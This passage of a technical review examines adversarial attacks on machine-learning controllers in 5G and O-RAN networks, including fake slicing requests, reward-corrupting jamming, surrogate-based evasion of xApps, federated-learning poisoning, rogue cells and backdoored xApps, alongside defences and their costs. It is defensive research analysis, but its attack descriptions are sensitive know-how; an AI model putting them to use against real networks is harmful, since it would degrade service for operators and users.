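The attacker sends requests no more often than an ordinary user. Her program learns only which requests the controller tends to grant and doesn't reproduce the controller's table.

Over the last 1,000 of 10,000 slots, the reward from real requests was 523, compared with 1,783 without an attack. The total reward rose to 2,593 because the controller counted the fake requests as successes. An operator who monitored only the total would have thought the network was doing better.

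The surrogate contributed little to this result. An attacker who always requested a single block, with no learning at all, reduced the real reward to 614. Shi and Sagduyu also ran the attack against three schedulers that do not learn:

| Scheduler | Reward without attack | Reward from real requests under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,783 | 523 | 71% |
| Highest immediate reward | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
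| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random choice | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

The scheduler that takes the highest immediate reward did worse than Q-learning in normal use but better under attack. Shi and Sagduyu explain that Q-learning learns to reserve resources for valuable requests, so it withholds them from real requests with low weights. But every scheduler lost more than half its reward from real requests, so most of the damage does not depend on learning.

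Much of the attack's effect arises because the base station accepts the declared priority. When the fake requests carried random weights, the real reward fell only to 1,161. In a commercial network, the operator sets priorities according to the subscription, so the attacker would need subscriptions with the highest priority. She would also need a radio that can sense free blocks, but it need not be very accurate, since sensing errors of up to 20 per cent changed the real reward by at most about 7 per cent. This is the slicing attack closest to what an attacker with ordinary devices could do.

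The attack weakens only slowly as more users share the model. With 50 users, the real reward still fell by 46 per cent, from 3,859 to 2,100. If all users sent requests at the same rate, the attacker sent only about 2 per cent of them.

### Jamming that corrupts the reward

An attacker can also interfere with what the controller learns. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) simulated a jammer that makes the controller's decisions fail without changing its inputs. When the jammer jams a resource block that the controller has just assigned, the phone reports a failed transmission and the controller receives no reward, so it learns to treat a good decision as a bad one.

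Suppose the estimate for serving a request is 10, with 4 for the request itself and 6 for what follows. If the attacker jams that block, r is 0 instead of 4. With α at 0.1, as in the simulation, the estimate falls to 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 6 − 10) = 9.6. After ten such failures, it is about 7.4. Once the jamming stops, the controller needs 31 successful attempts to bring the estimate back above 9.9, but it may seldom try that action if another now has a higher estimate.

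The jammer's surrogate is again a Q-learning program. It senses which blocks are free, chooses up to a fixed number to jam and counts a success whenever it detects a phone's failure notice, which it can recognize by length and timing without decoding it. The attacker needs no subscription but does need a transmitter that can target individual blocks within a fraction of a millisecond, which an ordinary phone cannot do.

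Shi and colleagues simulated 30 users and 11 blocks. The controller's average reward without an attack was 3.032 per slot. The jamming lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds, and the network counted as recovered once its average reward over the latest 1,000 slots returned to 3.032. The table gives the results for jamming up to five blocks at once. Losses are counted from the end of the jamming until recovery, and the last column shows the loss that the averaging alone would produce.

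| Choice of blocks to jam | Recovery time (slots) | Largest drop in average reward | Accumulated loss | Loss expected from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | 2,038 | 2.714 | 1,410 | 1,357 |
| Most immediate failures | 1,365 | 1.772 | 889 | 886 |
| Random | 1,202 | 2.273 | 1,141 | 1,137 |

The longest recovery took 2,086 slots (0.48 seconds) and followed jamming of up to four blocks with the surrogate. About half of that time comes from how recovery was measured. Even if the controller returned to normal as soon as the jamming stopped, the average would take 1,000 slots to recover, because the affected slots would drop out of it one by one. The shortfall in the average would shrink roughly linearly, so the accumulated loss would be about half the largest drop times 1,000. The reported losses are almost exactly that size.

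Jamming with the surrogate had longer-lasting after-effects, but after the first 1,000 slots the remaining gap in reward averaged only about 0.05 per slot, less than 2 per cent of the normal reward. The simulation therefore gives good evidence that selective jamming does harm while it lasts, since the average reward fell by up to 90 per cent, but little evidence that the corrupted reward does much harm afterwards.

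Shi and colleagues also tried three defences. The controller can stop learning when its average reward drops by 10 per cent, or choose at random among actions that look nearly as good as the best. The phones can send their failure notices on blocks that the attacker is not jamming. In a smaller network with five blocks, combining all three defences reduced the accumulated loss from 418 to 321 when the attacker could jam two blocks, but increased it slightly, from 253 to 267, when she could jam only one.

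### Jamming and service-level agreements

Reward is an abstract score, and a customer would care more about the contract. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, therefore built SLAs into a similar simulation. Their controller replaces the table with a neural network and divides 11 blocks among three slices:

| Slice | Blocks needed | Share of slots with a request | Requests the SLA requires it to serve |
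|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Ultra-reliable, low-latency service | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Large numbers of sensors and machines | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The controller checks each SLA over the latest 20 slots, along with a minimum data rate. It loses 2 points of reward for every slice that breaches these requirements. The attacker can jam five blocks at a time. She also trains a neural network as a surrogate, while the controller's policy stays fixed.

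The attacker's network learned to leave broadband alone, since jamming it would use up the whole budget. It jammed the low-latency and machine slices instead, which together need only four blocks. Violations were negligible before the attack and severe in those two slices during it. Once the jamming stopped, broadband recovered first. The controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked. Tashman and Cherkaoui show the violation rates and recovery in graphs but give no numbers for either. They also describe broadband as barely affected in one experiment and persistently in breach in another.

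The slow recovery is partly due to the contract's terms. The low-latency slice makes about eight requests in a 20-slot window, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5 per cent, below the required 95. The slice then stays in breach until that failure drops out of the window, however well the controller performs.

More basically, this network doesn't need a learned controller. The three slices need only nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so a fixed rule that served every request would never run out. A jammed transmission would also fail under any rule. The study shows that a jammer with a limited budget can break SLAs, but not how much of the harm comes from misleading the controller and how much from the jamming itself. Running the fixed rule under the same jamming would have separated the two.

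### A good signal that looks bad

Habler and colleagues simulated an attack on traffic steering by someone who controls only a phone. They used an open-source version of the near-real-time RIC in which four xApps work in sequence. One collects measurements, another checks every 10 milliseconds for phones with unusually poor service, a third predicts how good those phones' service would be in neighbouring cells, and the last decides whether to move them. The attacker tries to make a phone with an excellent signal appear to have a poor one. The network would then waste resources analysing and moving the phone, and engineers might see so many false alerts that they began to ignore them.

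The software release lacked the prediction xApp and worked only on a fixed set of simulated data. Habler and colleagues therefore attacked one component, a random forest that rates a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. Their method, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's ratings. It starts with one poor signal and one excellent signal, tries points between them until it finds where the rating changes, and then adjusts the result along that boundary. The model rated the final signal poor, although thresholds set by experts marked it as excellent. The paper shows one case and gives no success rate.

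This attack would be much harder to carry out from a real phone. The search began with two signals from the training set, which an attacker who controls only a device has never seen. It also needs a rating after every attempt, but an attacker using a phone can see only whether the network moves the phone to another cell. The model's inputs also include cell-wide counters that one phone cannot set freely. The experts' thresholds gave the right answer when the model did not, which may be the more useful finding for an operator. An operator could catch such disagreements by running the thresholds alongside the model.

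Habler and colleagues also describe a poisoning attack on the same application. Compromised phones would send manipulated signals, the system would store them with its own wrong ratings, and the next model would learn from those errors and rate other people's phones wrongly. They did not run this attack, although *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) lists their study under both evasion and poisoning. The attack Habler and colleagues describe requires full knowledge of the model, which their threat analysis does not assume a device has. It would also do much less harm if the operator used the experts' thresholds to label new data, because the manipulated signals would then get the right labels.

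### Fake base stations in a shared forecast

Some attacks on shared models cannot be carried out with phones alone. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) attacked traffic forecasting by federated learning, in which each base station trains a copy of the model on its own traffic and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines the parameters and returns the result for another round of training.

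The attacker adds fake base stations to the group. They need no traffic data at all. If θ is the current value of a parameter and θ₀ its value in a reference model that the attacker has chosen, each fake station sends

ηθ₀ + (1 − η)θ

where η sets the strength of the attack. It starts at 10, and the attack program raises it towards 20.

Suppose θ₀ is 0, the current value is 1 and η has reached 20. Each fake station sends −19. If a fifth of the stations are fake and the honest ones send 1, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−19) = −3. If the honest stations stay close to −3 in the next round, the fake ones send 57 and the average becomes about 9. The parameter triples in size and changes sign every round, so the model soon becomes useless.

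Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 base stations with real traffic data from Milan. The normal forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.211. When a fifth of the stations were fake and the server used a plain average, the error rose above 100, the point beyond which they did not record exact values.

Taking the median of the submitted values protected well against 5 and 10 per cent fake stations, with errors of 0.229 and 0.258, but the error passed 100 again with 20 per cent. A new defence that discards outlying values held the error to 72, which is still far too high for a usable forecast. Other ways of making forecasting models robust need separate tests.

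Zhang and colleagues argue that imitating a base station is cheaper than breaking into a real one. That may be true of the radio equipment, but an operator knows which sites it owns, so the attacker would have to get the training server to accept many unknown ones. Hijacked phones could not do this. They could add traffic at genuine base stations, but the simulation did not test that.

### Interference with channel measurements

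A base station with many antennas needs a detailed description of the radio channel to aim its signal at a phone. The phone measures the channel using known signals called pilots. Researchers have proposed compressing this measurement with two neural networks, one on the phone to encode it and one at the base station to reconstruct it. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who transmits at the same time as the pilots, which distorts the phone's measurement. The phone encodes and sends the distorted measurement correctly, so error checks on the feedback detect nothing.

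The attacker transmitted with 40 per cent of the pilots' energy. She had a direct line of sight to the phone and knew the general properties of the path between them, but not its exact state. The attack raised the error in the reconstructed channel from about 8 per cent of the channel's energy to 121 per cent, which is worse than if the base station had reconstructed nothing. The data rate fell by 26 per cent, from 3.290 to 2.429 bits per second per hertz. Random noise of the same energy had little effect, with an error of 9 per cent and a rate of 3.277.

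Without a line of sight, the same kind of attack was much weaker and left the rate at 3.217. It was powerful again when the attacker knew the exact state of her path to the phone, which is hard to learn in practice.

The simulated attacker has capabilities far beyond those of a hijacked phone. She has 32 antennas, synchronises her signal with the base station's, and has full knowledge of both neural networks and the pilot schedule. Someone who already controls the phone could simply send false feedback about its channel, so pilot injection matters mainly for phones that the attacker does not control.

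Zhai and colleagues then trained the two networks on distorted measurements and let the attacker adapt to the new version. The error under attack fell from 121 to 59 per cent, but the data rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586, so the retraining recovered less than half of the lost speed. They trained a separate version for each combination of radio path and attack strength, but a real phone would not have the information to choose the right version in advance.

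## Testbed attacks by hostile applications and cells

In a simulation, the attacker's calculations usually take no time and her false values arrive exactly as she planned. On a testbed with radio hardware and running control software, she has to finish before the controller makes its next decision, noise changes the signal on the way, and the software may overwrite her data. Researchers can also measure the data rate that a phone actually gets. But in the two most detailed testbed studies, the attacker has far more than a phone, with a malicious application on the operator's controller in one and a whole cell under her control in the other.

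### Hiding a jammer from an xApp

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked an xApp that detects jamming. Its neural network checks the phone's signal for interference using a spectrogram, an image of the signal's energy over time and frequency. If it detects interference, the xApp instructs the base station to adapt its coding to the conditions. Otherwise the base station uses a fixed setting.

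The attacker controls an xApp on the same controller as the victim. She records the victim's inputs and outputs, trains a surrogate model on them, and uses the surrogate to calculate a perturbation that should change the victim's output. Her xApp then adds the perturbation to the data in the controller's shared database. The best surrogate, trained on 3,000 spectrograms, matched the victim's output in 99.6 per cent of cases.

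The controller's speed limited the attack. Calculating a disturbance for one spectrogram took 4 seconds with the best surrogate, so 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms would have passed unaltered. A smaller surrogate took 1.4 seconds, which would have left 64.5 per cent unaltered. These figures imply that a new spectrogram arrived about every half second. The team therefore calculated a single universal disturbance in advance and added it to every spectrogram.

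The table shows the victim's accuracy. Half of the images contain interference, so guessing would give 0.5. The first column gives the most the attacker may change any value in the image, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change | Best surrogate, tailored | Best surrogate, universal | Smaller surrogate, tailored | Smaller surrogate, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.969 |
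| 0.3 | 0.398 | 0.745 | 0.489 | 0.847 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.598 |

The universal disturbance did little harm when it was small. It did a lot at 0.5, but an operator who checks the stored data should easily spot a change of half the scale. Keeping the model secret gave little protection, since full knowledge of it lowered the limit an attacker needed by only 0.09.

In the service test, a phone sent data while a jammer transmitted. When the xApp worked normally, the base station adapted and kept errors low. Under the universal attack, the xApp failed to detect the jammer, the base station stayed on its fixed setting, the data rate fell and more blocks failed. Gajjar and colleagues show this in graphs but don't give numbers. They used the smaller surrogate because the larger one was too slow. However, speed hardly matters for a disturbance calculated in advance, so a better-prepared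 attacker might have done more damage.

Part of the weakness comes from the xApp's design. A base station that always adapted its coding, as base stations normally do, would not depend on the xApp's output.

### Switching off busy cells

The same team attacked an rApp that saves energy by switching cells on and off. Each area has one coverage cell, which reaches about 2 kilometres, and two smaller capacity cells that add speed at busy times. The rApp's neural network takes the load on these cells and their neighbours as input and outputs one of six commands. The team trained it on 40 days of load data, recorded every 15 minutes in a real city network.

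In this attack, the attacker wanted one particular wrong command. With changes of up to 0.5, the most effective surrogate produced that command in 69 per cent of attempts and some wrong command in 90 per cent. An attacker who knew the model achieved 79 and 95 per cent. With changes of up to 0.1, the surrogate's rates fell to 15 and 25 per cent. If the scale for load runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can make a cell at 80 per cent load appear to be at 30 per cent, a very large falsification of a quantity that the base station counts.

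Time was less of an obstacle, since calculating 500 tailored disturbances took just under 30 minutes, or 3.6 seconds each. An attacker could therefore prepare about 250 between two load readings and would need a universal disturbance only for a larger network.

The team measured the effect on service using a commercial emulator from the test-equipment maker Keysight, with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at the busiest time. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which was already serving others, and total throughput dropped suddenly. This result also appears only as a graph.

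Gajjar and colleagues then tested two defences. With defensive distillation, a successful attack on the xApp needed an average change only 0.05 larger than before. Adversarial training, with 10,500 manipulated examples alongside 1,500 normal ones, raised the average by 0.16, but the attack still worked at an average change of 0.35. For the rApp, adversarial training was better overall, though not against small changes, where distillation was better. The defenders made their training examples with the same surrogate model that the attacker used. A real operator wouldn't know which surrogate an attacker had used, so adversarial training might protect less well in practice.

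### A cell that reports better service than it gives

Aizikovich and colleagues assume the attacker runs a cell. Operators sometimes share radio sites, and the company that runs a cell may be paid for each device it serves, so it has a reason to attract more. Their *Rogue Cell* attack targets the chain of traffic-steering xApps that Habler and colleagues studied. The cell sends the controller slightly false performance figures, calculated with a surrogate of the prediction model. The model then forecasts better service in that cell than users would get, and the controller moves devices there.

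The test network had six cells and 50 moving devices. The hostile cell served an average of 4.27 devices when its reports were true and 10.61 when they were false, an increase of 148.5 per cent. The paper gives the increase as 248.5 per cent, which is the second average as a percentage of the first. One neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21, which accounts for nearly all of the gain.

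When two cells sent false reports at the same time, the first cell's average rose from 4.56 to 11.21 devices and the second's from 8.97 to 13.83. The devices' starting positions also had a large effect. One honest cell averaged 14 devices in one normal run and 7 in the other. The team therefore started each attack from the same conditions as its comparison run, which makes the similar gains in both tests more convincing. They counted devices but did not report how much service quality fell.

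The detector uses autoencoders trained on each cell's normal reports, with information from the other cells as context. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy and caught every malicious report in the test, but 4.2 per cent of its alarms were false.

These figures imply that about 18 per cent of the test reports were malicious and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the normal ones. In a live network, malicious reports would probably be much rarer. If one report in 1,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row before raising an alarm removed the false alarms in the test, at the risk of missing some attacks. The team chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the attack, which an operator facing an unknown attack would not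 have.

| Experiment | Real parts | Simulated parts | What the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming detector | Radio link (LTE, the 4G standard), base station software, jammer, controller | None of the main parts, but a simplified link joined controller and base station | An xApp that can read and write shared data |
| Cell switching | Load data used for training | Phones, traffic and cells in the emulator | An rApp that can alter load data |
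| Traffic steering | Controller software and its xApps | Phones, cells and radio signals | A cell and its reports |

### How an insider gets that access

O-RAN's security requirements make it hard for an outsider to install an application. The operator signs each application's certificate, and the controller must authenticate an xApp before the xApp can use the shared database. Rules based on the application's role then limit what it may read or change. Gajjar and colleagues point out that a valid signature does not show what the code will do. A supplier's product could contain hidden code that activates after approval, or the operator might grant write access when read access would be enough.

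*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* assumes that a malicious xApp can write to these databases, citing a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group that found they had no robust access control. The attack it describes replaces letters in stored signalling messages with near-identical ones from other alphabets, which a person reading the log would miss. The requirements and this finding can both be accurate if products do not yet meet the requirements.

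*rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) addresses attacks that alter a harmless application after the operator has approved it. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) covers an attack that does not use an application. It assumes that the attacker either controls a base station or intercepts its connection to the controller, and falsifies the performance reports before they reach the controller.

An attacker with this much access can disrupt the network without fooling a model. In an experiment in *VOTA* (2025), a malicious xApp could crash a base station component by repeatedly sending it subscription requests.

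### What a phone could change at the source

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes three types of attacker that researchers often confuse. The first owns devices and creates real conditions, which the network measures correctly. The second forges a limited number of measurements. The third controls a base station. The hostile cell is the third type, and a malicious application that edits data is closest to the second. A phone can forge only its own reports.

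A phone could not reproduce the most harmful result of the rApp attack, which was switching off a busy cell. The attacker had to understate the cell's load to do that, whereas phones are better at raising it, as in the earlier cell-sleep example. The rApp also uses the load on neighbouring cells as an input, so extra traffic there might affect its output in less obvious ways, but the study did not test this.

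Phones can partly influence traffic steering because the cell's figures include averages of signal measurements from the phones it serves. A phone that overstates its signal by 20 decibels raises the average by 5 decibels in a cell with four phones and by 1.4 decibels in a cell with 14. A hostile cell can report any average.

The jamming detector is more exposed because its spectrogram contains whatever arrives at the base station's antenna. An attacker with a programmable radio could add energy to the spectrogram, but would struggle to copy the calculated disturbance, which also darkens some parts of it. The attacker would also be unable to see the spectrogram or the xApp's output. Causing a false alarm would probably be easier than hiding a jammer.

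The largest effect from a single false report comes from a simulation of a conventional scheduler with no learned model. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, studied the rank indicator, a phone's report of how many data streams it can receive at once. If a phone claims too many, the transmission fails. The proportional-fair rule described earlier then gives that phone priority because it has received so little. In the simulation, a phone's score is

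log₂(1 + γ) / (R + 1)

where γ is its signal quality and R its average of delivered data. After each half-millisecond slot, the scheduler multiplies R by 0.95 and adds 0.05 times the bits delivered.

If an honest phone receives 100,000 bits in one slot, its R rises by 5,000, of which about 30 remains 100 slots later. The lying phone's R is still near zero, so at equal signal quality its score is about 30 times as high. With four phones in the cell, the lying phone took 94 to 95 per cent of the downlink slots, and the longest wait for an honest phone averaged 41 to 56 milliseconds. A scheduler that served the phones in turn kept each phone's share at a quarter.

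The attack works only if the real channel supports fewer streams than the system allows. Barker and colleagues do not claim that it would work over the air. Their simulated base station also kept accepting the false report no matter how often delivery failed. A limit on repeated failures might stop the attack.

### Experiments with real hostile devices

Several recent testbeds include a hostile device. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata*, connected a programmable radio to a 5G base station as an ordinary subscriber. Without breaking into anything, the radio changed one of the network's own measurements. When it transmitted 4 decibels above its permitted level, the signal quality measured by the base station rose by about 3.7 decibels, while the radio's channel quality indicator (CQI) barely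 changed.

A check for such contradictions flagged 18 to 24 per cent of the samples, compared with less than 1 per cent in normal use. Short transmissions in resource blocks that the base station had not assigned to the device produced contradictions in up to 53 per cent of samples. However, the devices stood still in a shielded room, and measurements from moving phones vary much more. A device that also raised its reported CQI might pass the first check.

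*Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* reports a 2026 experiment in which a modified device repeatedly sent the short signal that phones use to request a connection. The signals caused the base station to raise its estimate of background noise, which led it to ignore requests from a commercial Samsung phone. The base station followed a fixed rule, but a learned function that relied on the same noise estimate would receive the same distorted value.

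Other experiments attack the radio link. In *When the UE Turns Adversary* (2026), a programmable radio inside the network selectively jams other users' transmissions. To do this, it must react within the scheduler's tight time limits. *RAN Tester UE* (2025) describes a platform that lets operators test their own equipment against jamming, malformed messages and floods of connection requests. In its jamming test, two phones lost signal quality until the network dropped them.

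None of these four experiments attacked a learned function. Villa and colleagues found a similar gap in their O-RAN database, which lists 26 threats to devices but no experiments on them. For the near-real-time RIC, it lists 77 threats and about 25 studies. They say the RIC gets attention partly because its software is freely available, and suggest that researchers tend to treat device security as a matter for conventional mobile networks. Equipment should not be the main obstacle to a combined test, because Gajjar's and Ganiuly's teams used the same family of programmable radios.

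## Tests of defences and what they cost

Most of the defences described so far come from attack studies, which tested them against their own attacks. Fewer studies focus on the defence and measure how much it reduces accuracy or increases false alarms, delay or energy use.

An operator can defend a learned function at seven points between a device's report and the network's response:

| Defence | How it works | Attack it fits | Attack it misses |
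|---|---|---|---|
| Checking reports | Compares a report with the network's own measurements | False signal reports and positions | Real traffic and real movement |
| Removing inputs | Leaves out data that devices can set | False reports | Manipulation of the remaining inputs, such as traffic counts |
| Limiting influence | Caps the effect of each device | False data from one or a few devices | Many hostile devices in the same cell |
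| Filtering retraining data | Removes or isolates suspicious records | Poisoning | Evasion; poison that resembles normal data |
| Training for robustness | Adds manipulated examples with the right answers | Small changes like those in training | New kinds of change; false reports that would be true of another device |
| Detecting anomalies | Flags unusual inputs or behaviour | Crude manipulation | Manipulation within normal variation |
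| Falling back to a fixed rule | Replaces the model when the network nears a limit | Attacks that push the network towards that limit | False inputs to the monitor; small losses within the limit |

### Checks, removals and caps

The testbed check by Ganiuly and colleagues covered timing as well as signal strength. A phone must transmit slightly early so that its signal arrives in the right slot, and the base station tracks how early. When the hostile radio let its timing drift quickly, 35 to 41 per cent of samples contained contradictions by the end of six minutes. Its signal quality and CQI stayed close to normal, so checking them would not have exposed it.

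These percentages are per sample, but an operator has to judge devices. A radio that transmitted 2 decibels too strongly produced contradictions in 9 to 12 per cent of samples. At ten samples a second, that is at least 54 a minute, compared with about 6 for a normal device with a 1 per cent rate. Even a weak sign in each sample can therefore identify a stationary device quickly. But none of the 21 hostile runs involved a false CQI report.

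Removing an input works well only if the network can replace the information. In tests by Apruzzese and colleagues, removal barely affected the CQI model's accuracy but reduced the slicing model's by a third. Al-Eryani calculated how many of its own measurements a network would need to be able to ignore devices' reports. His simulated network is a ring of six cells. A monitor estimates their loads from six figures based on phones' reports, plus a few counters kept by the base stations. Load that leaves one cell moves to its neighbours, so a series of readings from one counter also contains information about the cells around it.

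With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted phone-based figure. With three, it could tolerate corruption in all six, because the counters alone were enough to work out every cell's load. Two neighbouring counters did better than two far apart. These results assume measurements without noise, and real traffic can still raise the counters' readings.

A cap on each device's influence lets the network keep using device reports while limiting the damage a false one can do. In the earlier case of a cell with four phones, one report that is 20 decibels too high raises the average by 5 decibels. If the other three phones report equal signals and the network treats any report more than 6 decibels from the median as 6 decibels away, the average rises by only 1.5 decibels. The cap also makes the network record an honest phone's unusually good signal less accurately. Two hostile phones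 out of four would move the median, so a cap gives little protection against a botnet concentrated in one cell.

### Dividing the training data, and the energy it takes

Poisoning gives an operator more time to respond than evasion does, because retraining happens offline. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and chooses the answer with the most votes. A poisoned record enters only one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. If 15 models split 9 to 6, an attacker has to change at least two votes to reverse the result.

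Despite the paper's title, the test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, rather than network data. With 15 groups, accuracy stayed around 80 per cent. The attack made the models misclassify fewer than 1 per cent of the targeted pictures when up to 15 per cent of the data was poisoned, but 28 per cent when 40 per cent was poisoned.

Isolating the poisoned pictures in a few groups probably does not explain the good results. If the poisoning rate refers to all 50,000 training pictures, even 5 per cent would put about 167 altered pictures in each of the 15 groups. Every model would then have been trained on some, and the voting guarantee applies only when most groups are clean.

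Losada and colleagues measured electricity use with 15 groups and with 500. Using 500 groups took over 200 watt-hours more, which they describe as an increase of more than 10 per cent, so the total was roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. It also left each model with only 100 pictures and reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on electricity use.

They didn't measure the energy needed to train a single undefended model, so the result shows how much energy extra groups add but not how much the whole defence adds. At 2 kilowatt-hours per training run, retraining one shared model weekly would use about 100 kilowatt-hours a year. Retraining separate models of that size for 10,000 cells would use about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would matter for a function meant to save energy. The voting method also runs 15 models for every decision, and Losada and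 colleagues note that few defences are fast enough for O-RAN's time limits.

### Robustness against accuracy in traffic forecasting

*Breaking Boundaries*, the 2023 forecasting study, measured how much a defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. It used hourly call volumes from 100 base stations in Milan, with seven weeks for training and one for testing. An LSTM predicted each hour's volume from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. The attack changed one or more of these three inputs by up to 30 per cent of the range of traffic volumes.

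The researchers compared this ordinary forecaster with two defended versions. One was an identical network trained only on manipulated sequences. The other was a chain in which a classifier flagged suspicious sequences, an autoencoder cleaned them, and the ordinary forecaster made the prediction. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the tests:

| Sequences altered | Inputs altered in each | Ordinary forecaster | Adversarial training | Classifier and cleaning |
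|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.0212 | 0.0513 | 0.0251 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.0434 | 0.0532 | 0.0377 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled the error on clean data. The volumes had an average standard deviation of 0.26, so always predicting a station's mean volume would give an error of roughly 0.07 (0.26 squared). The adversarially trained forecaster did only slightly better than that, and it probably resisted the attack partly because it had learned to make little use of its inputs. It was trained on manipulated sequences alone, whereas designers often mix in clean ones, and this may have made the problem worse.

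Classification and cleaning raised the error on clean data by only 9 per cent. But the forecaster with this defence did better than the ordinary one only when the attacker changed at least two of the three inputs. With one input changed, the ordinary forecaster was more accurate even when the attacker altered every sequence. An operator who expects only limited manipulation might therefore do better with no defence.

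The classifier wrongly flagged about 39 per cent of clean sequences, probably because call volumes naturally vary so much. This did little harm, since a false alarm only sent the sequence through the cleaning step.

Later work considered models trained by many participants. In *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025) protected the privacy of each participant's data and used regularisation, which constrains the model's parameters, to reduce the effect of hostile participants. Kirana and colleagues warn that adversarial training can fit a model so closely to known attacks that it becomes weaker against new ones, and that it may need more computing power than radio equipment has. They recommend combining it with input checks and anomaly detection.

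### Cleaning the inputs of a backdoored xApp

An operator that buys an xApp may be unable to inspect or retrain it. An xApp with a backdoor planted during training works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its measurements, and then it takes harmful actions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that cleans the measurements before they reach the xApp.

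The xApp receives eight measurements, such as data rate, error rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. These numbers are closely related, because a better signal usually brings a higher data rate and fewer errors. The filter uses 2,048 clean examples to calculate the 20 main patterns in which the numbers vary together. It then reduces each new input to a combination of those patterns and discards the rest.

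For example, suppose two measurements are always equal in normal use and are currently (3, 3). A trigger that adds 1 to one and subtracts 1 from the other gives (4, 2). The nearest point with equal values is (3, 3), so the filter restores the original. A trigger that subtracts 2 from both gives (1, 1), which fits the normal pattern, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

Uddin and colleagues tested four ways of planting a backdoor, using recorded data from an O-RAN emulator. The table shows how much of the lost reward each defence restored:

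| Attack | What it alters in training | Filter, trigger outside normal patterns | Filter, trigger in ordinary measurements | Autoencoder, trigger in ordinary measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Every step of some runs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | Stored experience, by adding false records | 100% | 0.1% | 96% |
| SleeperNets | Rewards, with a trigger in part of a run | 100% | 22% | 95% |
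| BadRL | Only the most sensitive steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the third column are perfect because the researchers built those triggers entirely from what the filter removes. For the next column, they changed the ordinary measurements directly, lowering data rates and raising error rates. BadRL's trigger still lay almost entirely outside the normal patterns, so the filter removed it. The autoencoder did much better than the filter on the other triggers because it can learn more complicated relationships between measurements, though it needs its own training.

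A phone might create such a trigger without access to the controller, for instance by moving somewhere with poor reception. But uncompromised phones with poor reception could also activate the backdoor, and the operator might discover it in ordinary tests.

The filter depends on clean examples. When 10 per cent of its examples contained the trigger, recovery from the BadRL attack on ordinary measurements fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the filter had learned the trigger as a normal pattern. The filter also raises an alert whenever it removes more from an input than it did from 99 per cent of its examples. About 1 per cent of normal inputs will therefore cause false alerts, or some 860 a day for an xApp that makes one decision a second. The filter needs only two small matrix calculations per decision, so the delay should be short, but the researchers did not test it on a live controller.

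An operator can also search for a backdoor before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to try sequences of hostile actions against a controller. The program spends more time on sequences that reduce performance and replays the most promising ones to confirm the effect. In a simulated mobile network, it found a trigger in 73.5 per cent of searches when the backdoor rarely activated, compared with 12.1 per cent for an earlier method. When the backdoor activated easily, both methods found a trigger in about 94 per cent of searches. The program found no triggers in controllers without a backdoor.

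A trigger that escapes one search is probably hard for the next to find as well, so repeating a search helps less than it would if searches were independent. Three independent searches would miss only about 2 per cent of the rarely activated triggers. Chen and colleagues accept that rare triggers may go undetected.

Their program can also protect a controller in use. When it detects a known trigger, it simulates alternative actions and chooses the best. This restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. The process took 26 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for much of the near-real-time range but too slow for a 10-millisecond loop.

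### Why a 99 per cent detector should not block devices by itself

Suppose a network has 100,000 devices, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of hostile devices and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It flags 99 of the 100 hostile devices and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The hostile share of flagged devices is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

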